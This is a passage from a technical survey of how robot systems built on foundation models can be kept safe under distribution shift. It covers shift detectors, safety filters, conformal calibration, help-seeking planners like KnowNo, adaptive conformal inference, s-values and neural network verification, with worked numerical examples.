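In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) detect shifts from a robot's results instead of its images. They trained an arm to grasp mugs and proved, with 99% confidence, that it would fail on at most 10% of mugs from the training distribution. Their detector declares a shift if the failure rate on new objects is clearly above this limit. Engineers can set the maximum rates of false alarms and false all-clears, and the detector returns "unknown" when the evidence supports neither answer.

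When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, their detector detected the change after four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm. In another test, a simulated drone flew among obstacles in a layout that differed from training but was no harder. Two standard detectors that use the network's confidence flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while Farid and colleagues' detector flagged 0.1%. It also detected fan-generated wind, which the drone's depth images could not show.

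The detector can respond only after the robot has completed several trials and probably failed some of them. This delay is acceptable when a failure means a dropped bowl, but not when the robot may break down in the first puddle. The detector is therefore better suited to deciding when to withdraw a robot from a site than to refusing single inputs.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, built a much faster check for vision-language-action policies. One part of it is a learned gate:

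1. Run the policy on its finetuning data and record the features in its last layer, the numbers from which it computes the actions.
2. Compute the average and the spread of these features, separately for each position in the planned sequence of actions.
3. During operation, measure how far the current features are from the average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. This is called the Mahalanobis distance.
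4. Raise an alarm if the largest distance at any position exceeds a conformal threshold.

The method needs no failed runs and adds about 1% to 2% to computing time. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, under both familiar and unfamiliar starting conditions. They created the unfamiliar conditions by moving objects further than in training, changing colours and sizes, adding distractors, or replacing a toy carrot with another object. The robot could still complete the task in every case, so the tests did not cover situations where it should stop, such as a flood.

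The table shows results for the distance check alone, with an intended false-alarm rate of 5%. It omits a sixth real task, stacking cups, because the paper prints identical figures for both policies, presumably by mistake. The false alarms in simulation are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: successes flagged | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: successes flagged |
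|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 7% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 61% | 12% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| Stack T | 87% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Mixer | 89% | 17% | 24% | 0% |
| Simulation, four task suites | 100% | 1–7% | 20–44% | 4–6% |

The share of failures caught ranges from 1% to 100%, and on the kitchen task it depends almost entirely on which policy the robot runs. One reason is the small calibration set. With 20 successful runs and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores, so one unusual run can make the check insensitive. But the gap between policies was still large in the simulated tests, which used 100 calibration runs. X-VLA's perfect score in those tests may be partly due to run length, because they build on LIBERO, where failed runs last longer than successful ones.

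Some of the real false-alarm rates come from very few runs. On the Stack T task, only one or two successful X-VLA runs remained after the researchers set aside 20 for calibration, so the 0% false-alarm rate there means little.

VLA-FAIL also raises an alarm when the policy keeps changing its plan. On the five real tasks, the combined detector caught 52% to 100% of failures for X-VLA and 33% to 89% for π0.5, but it also flagged up to a third of the successful runs. Seligmann and colleagues state that the detector gives no formal safety guarantee and can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores an instruction.

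These rates count failed runs, many of which began in familiar conditions, so they are not detection rates for new inputs. But they show that an engineer can infer little from one good result. In simulation, the distance check caught roughly 30% of π0.5's failures. If the robot's gate stopped 30% of floodwater images, the worst-case error would be 12.2%, not much better than without a gate.

### What the restriction costs

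On dry days, a gate with a false-refusal rate of 5% stops a robot that checks 100 stretches of floor per hour about five times an hour. A fallback other than a full stop would cause less disruption. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) switch a simulated car from a fast policy to a cautious one when its recent prediction errors grow. This works only if feedback about those errors arrives promptly and slowing down makes the task easier. Refusals can also come all at once. If smoke spreads through a building, every robot in it may call for help within the same minute, as Waymo's cars did in the blackout.

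Refusing inputs becomes a bigger problem when the owner wants the robot to go anywhere. Suppose half of its inputs in a new home are of kinds that the calibration set lacked. A gate that stops 90% of these and 5% of the others refuses 47.5% of all inputs, and the worst-case error on the inputs it accepts is still 14%. The owner probably chose a foundation model because it can handle many things that nobody put in a calibration set. The gate also refuses inputs of this kind that the model would have got right thanks to its pretraining.

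Within a narrow domain, a small network trained for the site might do the job with less computation, and engineers could analyse it more easily. The foundation model needs fewer labelled examples, however, and in tests by Fillioux and colleagues, pretraining on broad data gave smaller prediction sets at the same coverage. Whether these advantages justify the extra computation depends on the site.

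The company can widen the domain by using the images the gate refuses, since each comes from a condition it has not calibrated for. Once people have labelled enough images from one condition, at least 42 for each answer in the robot's case, the engineers can audit that condition separately and set the gate to admit it. The domain then grows as fast as people can label the refused images. However, this process doesn't send the labellers any new inputs that the gate wrongly admits.

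## Checking the component's outputs before they are acted on

A gate that mistakenly admits an image of a puddle does no harm unless the robot drives into the water. Engineers can therefore leave the inputs unrestricted and check the actions instead. The foundation model proposes an action, and a smaller program called the checker accepts it, corrects it or replaces it with a fallback. Roboticists call this a safety filter. A checker can be simple enough to analyse completely, and if its assumptions hold, safety no longer depends on the distribution of the model's inputs.

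### The invariance argument

Suppose the robot is driving straight at an obstacle at 1.5 m/s, and its brakes slow it by b = 1 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/(2b) to stop, which is 1.125 m here. The model proposes an action every tenth of a second, and the checker works as follows:

1. Define failure as a distance d to the obstacle below zero.
2. Compute the margin h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would be left if the robot braked fully from now on. A state is safe if h is at least zero.
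3. Full braking keeps h constant, because the stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance the robot covers. Every safe state therefore has at least one action that leads to another safe state.
4. Predict the state at the end of the proposed step. If h is still at least zero there, accept the proposal. Otherwise, brake fully.
5. If the robot starts in a safe state, every step ends in a safe state, either because the checker verified it or because the robot braked. The distance never falls below zero.

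At 1.30 m from the obstacle, the model proposes to keep going. The checker accepts because this would leave 1.15 m, slightly more than the stopping distance. One step later, the same proposal would leave 1.00 m, so the checker brakes and the robot stops 2.5 cm short of the obstacle. This argument holds whether the model mistook the obstacle for a shadow or had never seen anything like it, and it uses no probabilities or radius.

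A set of states that a machine can always remain in is called invariant. According to Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, the two dominant ways to build safety filters are reachability analysis and control barrier functions. Reachability analysis computes a value for every state s from the equation

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a))},

where ℓ(s) is the current distance from failure and f(s, a) is the next state. V(s) is the smallest distance from failure that the machine will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. In the braking example, V is the margin h.

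A control barrier function also limits how fast the margin h may shrink, so the checker corrects proposals earlier and more gently. If h may shrink by at most a fifth per step, the robot at 1.30 m, which has a margin of 17.5 cm, must still have at least 14 cm after the next step. The checker therefore changes "keep going" to "slow down at 0.76 m/s²".

### Where the checker gets its facts

Cao and Bansal note that the classical methods assume a known model of the machine's dynamics and a well-specified set of failures. The checker also needs to know the machine's true state. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the robot that starts to brake at 1.15 m hits the obstacle at about 1.05 m/s. If the floor is dry but the checker overestimates the distance by 30 cm, the robot hits the obstacle at 0.74 m/s.

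Engineers can add a safety margin for errors whose size they can bound. If the brakes always slow the robot by at least 0.8 m/s² and the distance sensor is accurate to 5 cm, requiring 1.46 m of free floor ahead instead of 1.125 m keeps the robot safe. Engineers can often justify such assumptions about brakes and sensors with physics and workshop tests. A laser scanner, for example, measures distance without a learned model.

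The burst pipe can still make this checker fail. A scanner mounted at knee height measures free space above the water, so without a moisture sensor the checker lets the robot drive onto the wet floor, where it brakes less effectively.

If the distance comes from a camera and a pretrained detector, the checker is also vulnerable to distribution shift. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous move in 5% of cases and the detector misses 2% of obstacles. If the errors were independent, both would occur together in 0.1% of cases. But the same smoke or glare can cause both, so without further evidence the engineers can only say that they occur together in at most 2% of cases. They measured that 2% on calibration data, so it may not hold after a shift.

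### Enlarging the obstacles

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calibrates a pretrained detector for use with this kind of planner. The detector draws three-dimensional boxes around obstacles, and the method enlarges the boxes until they are likely to contain everything the robot could hit.

The robot's own motion makes the calibration difficult. If engineers calibrate on images from the robot's usual routes and then enlarge the boxes, the planner chooses different routes. The camera now views the furniture from new angles, and the calibration no longer applies. Dixit and colleagues avoid this by giving each room a single score:

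1. Collect a few hundred rooms with known obstacle positions.
2. In each room, run the detector from many sampled robot positions.
3. Find the smallest enlargement with which the boxes cover every obstacle from all of these positions. This is the room's score.
4. Compute the conformal threshold of the scores, and enlarge every box by that amount in new rooms.

The score uses the worst position in the room, so the guarantee holds for every route through the sampled positions, whichever planner chooses it. The guarantee therefore needs no radius for this kind of shift.

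For a target of 85% safe rooms, the boxes had to grow by 0.73 m on each side, which could easily block a furnished room. But the robot can shrink the blocked area as it moves by treating a place as occupied only if it was inside a box in every view so far. If the boxes from each position cover all obstacles, so does their overlap.

The robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms, though it reached its goal slightly less often than with the other methods. Dixit and colleagues then ran a four-legged robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs, and it was safe in 90% of them. When the threshold was based on the average error over positions instead of the worst error, the boxes grew by only 2 cm and the robot hit a chair in half of the trials.

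The guarantee assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, that obstacles don't move and that the robot's own position is known. The real trials did not fully meet the first assumption, because the calibration was done in simulation, where the test rooms had one to five chairs, and the real rooms had four to eight. Of the 30 real trials, 27 were safe, which is encouraging but compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 74% and 98%.

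Open-ended change in the rooms themselves remains a problem. If one room in ten contains something of a new kind, the worst-case share of unsafe rooms rises from 15% to 23.5%, by the same calculation as for the burst pipe. Stricter targets also require more calibration rooms. Dixit and colleagues want 99% confidence that the guarantee holds for the particular calibration set they drew, and at that confidence a target of 99% safe rooms requires at least 459 rooms.

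### Hazards that only a learned model can predict

Boxes and braking distances can't describe every failure. For example, nobody has a simple formula for when a robot arm will topple a stack of blocks, so researchers learn to predict it from data. A world model is a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A latent safety filter runs reachability analysis on these predictions. A classifier trained on labelled failures replaces the distance ℓ, and reinforcement learning approximates V and the safest action.

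The invariance argument now depends on the world model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how the argument can fail. Its world model was trained on data from a simulated car that had never entered one of two forbidden areas. When the model predicted a drive into that area, it showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have approved the drive.

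Their method, UNISafe, treats uncertain predictions as failures:

1. Train several small networks (five for the block tasks) to predict the next latent state. Measure how much they disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each of them expects.
2. Record this disagreement in held-out runs from the training distribution. For each run, take the level that only 5% of its steps exceed.
3. Set a conformal threshold on these levels.
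4. Count every predicted step above the threshold as a failure, and compute V again. The filter then steers away from known failures and also from situations that the world model cannot predict.
5. During operation, let the task policy act if V for the predicted next state is above a small margin. Otherwise, switch to the safest action.

As with the learned gate, the calibration limits only false alarms. In a new run from the training distribution, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps exceed the threshold.

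Seo and colleagues tested two task policies in simulation, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitation. A robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The harder version of the task varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

| Task policy and blocks | Failures, no filter | Failures, filter without uncertainty | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, UNISafe |
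|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation, ordinary | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Reinforcement learning, harder | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitation, harder | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

UNISafe cut failures by nearly half or more in every row, and the share of successful runs also rose. The filter without uncertainty made the imitation policy slightly worse, so a checker built on a poor model can do harm. But a failure rate of 15% to 31% still falls far short of the guarantee in the braking argument.

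Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay the actions from 50 runs that had knocked over a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignored uncertainty. These rates don't measure how often the robot finishes the game.

Seo and colleagues state that they have no guarantee for the whole system. Their method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear later. They also describe a rule that halts the robot if even the safest action is too uncertain. In demonstrations, the robot arm kept working when the target block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

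### Confident errors

Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score was no higher inside the zone than outside and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The networks still agreed because every run in their training data had the original speed.

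Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's errors while the robot moves. At every step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one it infers from the next camera image. It then draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest V inside the ball. A run of bad predictions enlarges the ball and makes the filter more cautious. In the slippery zone, it steered the car away in time.

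They also tested the filter on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Over 480 runs, they compared four filters on replays of successful and failed throws. When the world model received delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other three. UNISafe did well when the tomato was jerked out of the pan, an action it flagged as unfamiliar. Disagreement therefore seems to detect unusual actions better than it detects familiar-looking scenes that behave differently.

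This method sets the radius from data, but only after the prediction has failed, which can be too late. The braking robot detects that the wet floor has halved its braking force only when it brakes at 1.15 m, and by then it needs 2.25 m. The method also caps the radius at a value calibrated on earlier runs to exclude physically meaningless states, but a large enough error can exceed the cap. Cao and Bansal say that the filter is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

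Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, allow for model error before the machine moves. They use weighted conformal prediction to bound the errors of a learned dynamics model, with larger bounds where the model is less certain, and plan a path with enough room for all the states those errors could produce. They prove coverage and robustness under distributional drift. In tests on a car with four state variables and a quadcopter with twelve, they report better safety than with a fixed error bound. The method accounts for errors in predicting how the machine moves, but it doesn't help if the camera software misses an obstacle.

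### What a checker can express

Kojima and colleagues list the limits that robot software commonly enforces: maximum speeds and torques, virtual fences around permitted areas, and stops on contact. Hardware can add springs that absorb shocks and skin that senses people nearby. Most of these limits need only simple sensors and apply unchanged when a foundation model controls the robot.

| Requirement | What the checker has to measure | Usual source |
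|---|---|---|
| Stay below a speed limit | Wheel or joint speed | Motor sensors |
| Don't press too hard | Force or torque | Force sensors |
| Stay in the permitted area | Position | Map and localisation |
| Don't hit anything | Distance to obstacles, braking force | Range sensor or learned detector |
| Don't topple the stack | How the blocks will move | Learned world model |
| Take the object the user meant | The user's intention | None of these |

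The further down the table a requirement is, the more the checker depends on learned models. The last row is different because a robot can follow every physical rule and still do the wrong thing. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A checker for speed, force and collisions would accept either bowl, though the metal one could start a fire. Engineers who anticipated this could forbid metal in microwaves, but the rule would work only if the detector recognised metal. If both bowls were plastic, no physical rule would determine which one the user wanted.

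### Asking which option is right

Ren and colleagues' method, KnowNo, asks the user. It first narrows the language model's output from free text to a multiple-choice answer:

1. The language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses a letter, and the software reads the probability of each letter.
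3. A conformal threshold, calibrated on 400 scenarios with known answers, determines which options remain.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose, and if the right one is E, the person supplies the action.

Restricting answers to single letters makes their scores comparable because all the answers have the same length. The probability of a whole sentence depends on its length, so a long correct plan can score lower than a short wrong one. For tasks with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest score the right answer received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

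If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses a wrong plan only when the right option is missing from the set. Coverage of 85% therefore becomes a success rate of at least 85%. Ren and colleagues tested this on an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen:

| Trial | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
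| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | none |

The robots met their targets for correct plans but needed help in most trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed less than 85% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the chosen action, and the guarantee covers only the choice. Replacing the language model with GPT-3.5 left the share of correct plans at 87% but raised the help rate to 86%, because conformal prediction made the robot ask for help more often when the weaker model was uncertain.

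The guarantee requires each new scenario (the surroundings, the instruction and the user's goal) to come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting calibration data in the user's home, which would help with that household's usual requests. They also assume that the text describes the objects correctly. If the detector reports that a wet floor is dry, all the listed options may be wrong, and the robot may not ask for help.

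*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces this line of work from SayCan, which scores each skill by its relevance to the instruction and its chance of success in the current state, through KnowNo to methods that separate ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. Other successors try to ask fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) narrowed the output further, to a fixed menu of six actions such as "turn left" and "pick up", and trained a small language model to produce prediction sets with only one action. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the model needed help at every step before training. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and CoFineLLM reduced it to 9.7%. With CoFineLLM, half of the missions needed no help.

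Wang and colleagues also tested the model on 80 missions with objects absent from the calibration data, such as traffic cones and fire hydrants. Coverage was 98%, and the robot asked for help at 6% of the steps. This coverage was measured under one distribution shift and is not guaranteed. The new grid was also smaller (3 × 5 cells instead of 6 × 6), which may have made the missions easier.

When the model must choose from a fixed list of six actions, software can easily reject any output that isn't on the list, and engineers can analyse each action in advance. But this check accepts "pick up" even when the robot is facing the wrong object, and limiting the model to six actions removes most of its flexibility.

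People also make mistakes. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes a correct answer to every question and doesn't try to make its questions easy to answer. If the kitchen robot asks in 67% of trials and people choose the wrong answer 5% of the time, its failure rate can rise by more than three percentage points. A larger fleet may also ask more questions at once than its staff can answer, as Waymo's did in the blackout.

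## Guarantees that assume no distribution

When a person answers the robot's question, the answer shows whether the software's prediction set was right. The software can use this feedback to adjust its threshold after every input, which requires no radius and no model of how the inputs change. Engineers can also avoid choosing a radius by reporting how large a shift the component tolerates, or by proving a property for every input in a specified set.

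### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed allowed error of conformal prediction with a level α_t that changes at every step t. Suppose the target error rate α is 10%, the level starts at 0.1 and the step size γ is 0.01:

1. Build the next prediction set by split conformal prediction, with α_t as the allowed error.
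2. When the true answer arrives, set err_t to 1 if the set missed it and to 0 otherwise.
3. Set α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t). A miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001.
4. If the level falls below 0, return every answer. If it rises above 1, return none.

A set with every answer cannot miss, so a level below 0 always rises again. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the number of misses minus αT equals (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ, so the error rate over those steps differs from α by at most

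(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT).

With these settings the bound is 91/T. It holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that an adversary chooses. After 10,000 steps, or 100 hours for a robot that makes 100 checks per hour, the error rate is within 0.91 percentage points of 10%. After 100 steps the bound is 91 percentage points, which is too wide to rule out any error rate.

The same proof gives a tighter upper limit on the number of misses. The level starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.01, so the number of misses can exceed 10% of the number of steps by at most 11. This means the first 100 steps contain at most 21 misses.

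Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would fluctuate. They report results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. With the adaptive level, coverage over any two-year window varied around 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. In a replay of county vote forecasts from the 2020 US election, coverage with a fixed level dropped whenever the count moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive level kept it near 90%. In both cases the true answer was known before the next forecast.

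### Wrong whenever it answers

The average can be right even if the component is useless. Suppose the robot moves to a basement where deep water covers every path. The model outputs "clear" with high confidence every time, and the score of "blocked" is higher than any calibration score.

The first 12 sets contain only "clear", and all 12 are wrong. At 100 checks per hour this takes about seven minutes, if the first puddle doesn't disable the robot. The level is then below 0, so the next sets contain both answers and the robot stops. Each of these sets counts as correct and raises the level slightly, until the software again returns only "clear" and is wrong. From then on, nine sets with both answers follow each wrong one. The long-run error rate is exactly 10%, although the component is wrong every time it gives a single answer.

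Feedback is also harder to get than in the stock market. A set containing both "clear" and "blocked" needs no check because it cannot be wrong. If the set contains only "clear", the robot drives on and learns whether the path was clear, perhaps through a collision. If it contains only "blocked", the robot stops and never learns whether it could have passed, unless a person checks. Gibbs and Candès leave labels that arrive late or in large batches as an open problem, so labels from a periodic audit don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

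### The price of a strict average

Later work tries to make the method adapt faster and give more informative guarantees over short periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter intervals and no longer requires engineers to know the size of the shift. To turn this into a bound on coverage at a given time, it assumes that coverage changes smoothly with the level. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the software builds its prediction sets but keeps the rule for updating the level, so the long-run guarantee still holds.

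A strict limit on the average error rate can make individual predictions worse. A method with an error probability of exactly 10% at every step would make 1,000 errors in 10,000 steps, give or take about 30. The adaptive method may make at most 1,011, so it has to correct for a chance run of errors as if the distribution had shifted. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that, for a similar rule that moves the threshold directly with a constant step size, the probability of covering the next answer keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, even if the data distribution never changes.

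*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) finds that a method can keep average coverage within a tolerance of its target that shrinks like 1/√T over T steps, on every sequence, and still match ordinary conformal prediction up to a constant factor when the data are independent draws from one distribution. A tolerance that shrinks faster than this forces extra errors in coverage at individual steps, even when the distribution is known. The paper's method follows ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the number of errors would otherwise leave the permitted range.

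Shrinking the step size over time also makes the threshold fluctuate less, but it slows the threshold's response to a late shift. A step size proportional to t^(−0.6) falls to 1/250 of its original value after 10,000 inputs. If a pipe burst at that point, the threshold would hardly move at first.

Online data can also reveal that something has changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a test that ranks each new score among all earlier ones. Let p be the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. The software multiplies one factor per input, for example (1 − 0.9p)/0.55. If the inputs are exchangeable, the probability that this product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Suppose the robot has seen 1,000 ordinary images and starts the product when it enters a flooded corridor. If each new image has a higher novelty score than all earlier ones, the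 product passes 100 at the eighth image and raises an alarm without any labels. But a slightly darker camera could trigger the same alarm, and this simple product shrinks over a long dry period, which delays the alarm. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer it only as an illustration and point to more powerful versions.

### Coverage for the next input

Ideally, the planner would have a guarantee for the image in front of the robot. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows that exact coverage for every input is equivalent to exact coverage under every covariate shift that only reweights known inputs. Earlier work had proved that no method can achieve either from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

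They therefore guarantee coverage for a class of shifts that engineers choose beforehand. The class can consist of overlapping groups, such as dim images, glass doors and narrow corridors. With 1,000 calibration images and four groups, a group that makes up a tenth of the images gets at least the target coverage and at most about four percentage points more. This is stronger than a guarantee of average coverage over all images, and it holds from the first input. But someone has to name the groups, and the right answer for a given image must not change.

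### Reporting the breaking point

*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) observes that any statistical finding breaks down under arbitrary shifts. Asking which shifts break a finding is therefore more useful. Engineers can set the requirement first and then calculate how much the inputs can change before the component fails to meet it.

Suppose the planner can accept an error rate of 10%. By the mixture bound, the model stays within this limit if at most about 5.3% of its inputs are new. This assumes a calibration error of exactly 5%, but the engineers measured that error on only 1,000 images. With 95% confidence, the true calibration error is at most about 6.3%, which lowers the allowable share of new inputs to about 4%.

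Other changes have their own breaking points, calculated here from the earlier examples:

| Change | The 10% limit holds until |
|---|---|
| New inputs, all answered wrongly | 5.3% of images are new |
| Less light | 27% of images are dim |
| More obstacles, if the model misses half of them and makes no other mistakes | 20% of paths are blocked |
| Any reweighting of known images and answers | The cases the model gets wrong become twice as common |

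These allowances can't be used in full at the same time. If 20% of the familiar images are dim, the error rate on familiar images is already 8%, so the allowance for new inputs falls from 5.3% to 2.2%.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, turn the last row of the table into a general measure. They find the distribution Q closest to the data distribution P, by Kullback-Leibler divergence, at which a finding stops being true. The s-value is e raised to minus that divergence. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift can overturn the finding.

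If the finding is that the mean of some quantity Z is above or below zero, the search over all distributions reduces to a search over one number λ:

s = the minimum over λ of the average of e^(λZ) under P.

For the robot, Z is 0.9 when the model is wrong and −0.1 when it is right, so Z averages zero when the error rate is 10%. The minimum is about 0.98, at λ ≈ 0.75, which corresponds to a divergence of only 0.021.

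Datasets with nearly identical regression lines and the same p-value can have very different s-values. Gupta and Rothenhäusler calculated the s-value of the slope for four such datasets, all small and famous, and got 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. In the last two, no reweighting of the data could bring the slope to zero.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define directional s-values, which allow only one named variable's distribution to change. The robot's directional s-value for lighting is about 0.89. If the model's error on dim images were 9% instead of 32%, no change in the mix of bright and dim images could push the error above the 10% limit, and the directional s-value would be 0. Engineers can also use directional s-values to decide what to measure before a move. Gupta and Rothenhäusler give the example of a job programme that has run in New York and may start in Boston. If its benefit depends strongly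 on age, the organisers should find out the average age of job seekers in Boston. The robot's engineers could similarly use a light meter to measure the share of dim images in a new building, without needing labels.

Like any finite Kullback-Leibler radius, the s-value leaves out new inputs such as floodwater, for which engineers need the mixture bound.

### Can anyone judge a breaking point?

A sceptic could object that this only moves the problem, because an engineer who can't defend a radius of 5.3% can't know whether new inputs will stay below 5.3% either. The objection is mathematically fair, since the radius and the breaking point come from the same curve relating shift to error. Finding the breaking point means reading that curve in reverse, from the error to the shift.

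The order matters in practice because an engineer who chooses a radius can choose one that gives a convenient result, whereas the requirement and the calibration data determine the breaking point. The people who judge the breaking point may also know more than the engineer. For example, a building manager knows when the lamps are on and can say whether 27% of the robot's images will be dim. The objection seems wrong for changes like this one.

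It is much stronger for new inputs. In a 40-hour week, 5.3% is about two hours of nothing but new images, and maintenance records might show how often leaks, power cuts and building work last that long. But the manager can't count unrecorded hazards, and may not notice that a newly polished floor is unfamiliar to the model. The answer also depends on the period. A one-hour flood uses only half of the week's allowance, yet the model may be wrong on every image in that hour. If the period is a single hour with 100 checks, the sixth new image exceeds the limit.

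A universal threshold doesn't resolve this. Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but acknowledge that the threshold should depend on the expected shift. For a model with a 5% calibration error, the 0.6 rule would guarantee only an error rate below about 38%, which is useless for this robot.

A breaking point is worth reporting even when nobody can judge whether it is high enough, because the planner's designers then know that the 10% limit isn't guaranteed under open-ended shift. It can also be clearly too low. If a warehouse floods for a week every spring, a breaking point of 5.3% is obviously not enough for that week.

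### Proofs for every input in a set

Verification software tries to prove that a network's output meets a requirement for every input in a given set, however likely each input is. Suppose a tiny network computes 2a − b and outputs "blocked" if the result is positive. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so the output is "blocked" for all of these infinitely many inputs.

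For a larger network, the software carries such bounds from layer to layer, and they usually become looser along the way. If they are too loose to show whether the requirement holds, the software splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again on each. It stops when it finds a proof or an input that violates the requirement, or when it reaches the time limit.

An annual competition shows how far neural network verification can scale. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but its benchmark has only 18 questions, some of which involve changing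 a single pixel.

Transformers, the type of network behind most foundation models, are harder to verify. The two transformers in the competition's vision benchmark have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify small images with about 60% accuracy. Their designers used few layers and replaced a standard component to make verification easier. A language model with 7 billion parameters is roughly 90,000 times as large as the larger of the two.

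Even networks trained for verification can be hard to verify. Given 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers and 1,000 seconds for each question, the leading tool failed to finish 5% overall and 14% for the hardest network. This training also reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the two classifiers trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in every colour value correctly classified about 57% of ordinary images, and the tool could certify only about 35% of the images.

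The reach of these tools may grow quickly. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did most of the work on the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. Another tool, NNV, also offers a conformal prediction method for larger networks, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees, so engineers again depend on a distribution, this time over the inputs in the set.

### Choosing the set

Even with a larger verifier, engineers would still have to choose which set of images to verify. For the vision transformers, the set contains every image in which each colour value differs from the original by at most 1/255. On the robot's 224 × 224 images, these changes amount to a Euclidean distance of at most 1.5, compared with 22 for the black cable and 97 for halving the brightness.

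Enlarging the set soon makes the requirement wrong. To include the cable on an evenly grey corridor, the set must allow colour values to change by 0.5. Since they start at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the set then contains every possible image, including those for which "clear" is the wrong answer. The engineers would need a set that includes all clear corridors and no blocked ones, and nobody can define one in terms of pixels.

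Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes:

- One benchmark in the 2026 competition moves the camera by a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot driving at 1.5 m/s covers that distance in seven millionths of a second.
- In another, a generative network distorts handwritten digits. The proof covers the distortions that this network can produce, so it is only as realistic as the generator.
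- For language, researchers reword a sentence, convert the versions to embeddings and draw a box around them. The verifier then checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters on every point in the box, but doesn't check the much larger model that produced the embeddings. A user's wording may fall outside the box.

The difficulty also arises when engineers describe the machine's motion instead of its images. In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) use recorded runs to calculate which states a machine can reach, and allow each run to deviate by up to a radius R. They say R can be chosen by the designer or estimated.

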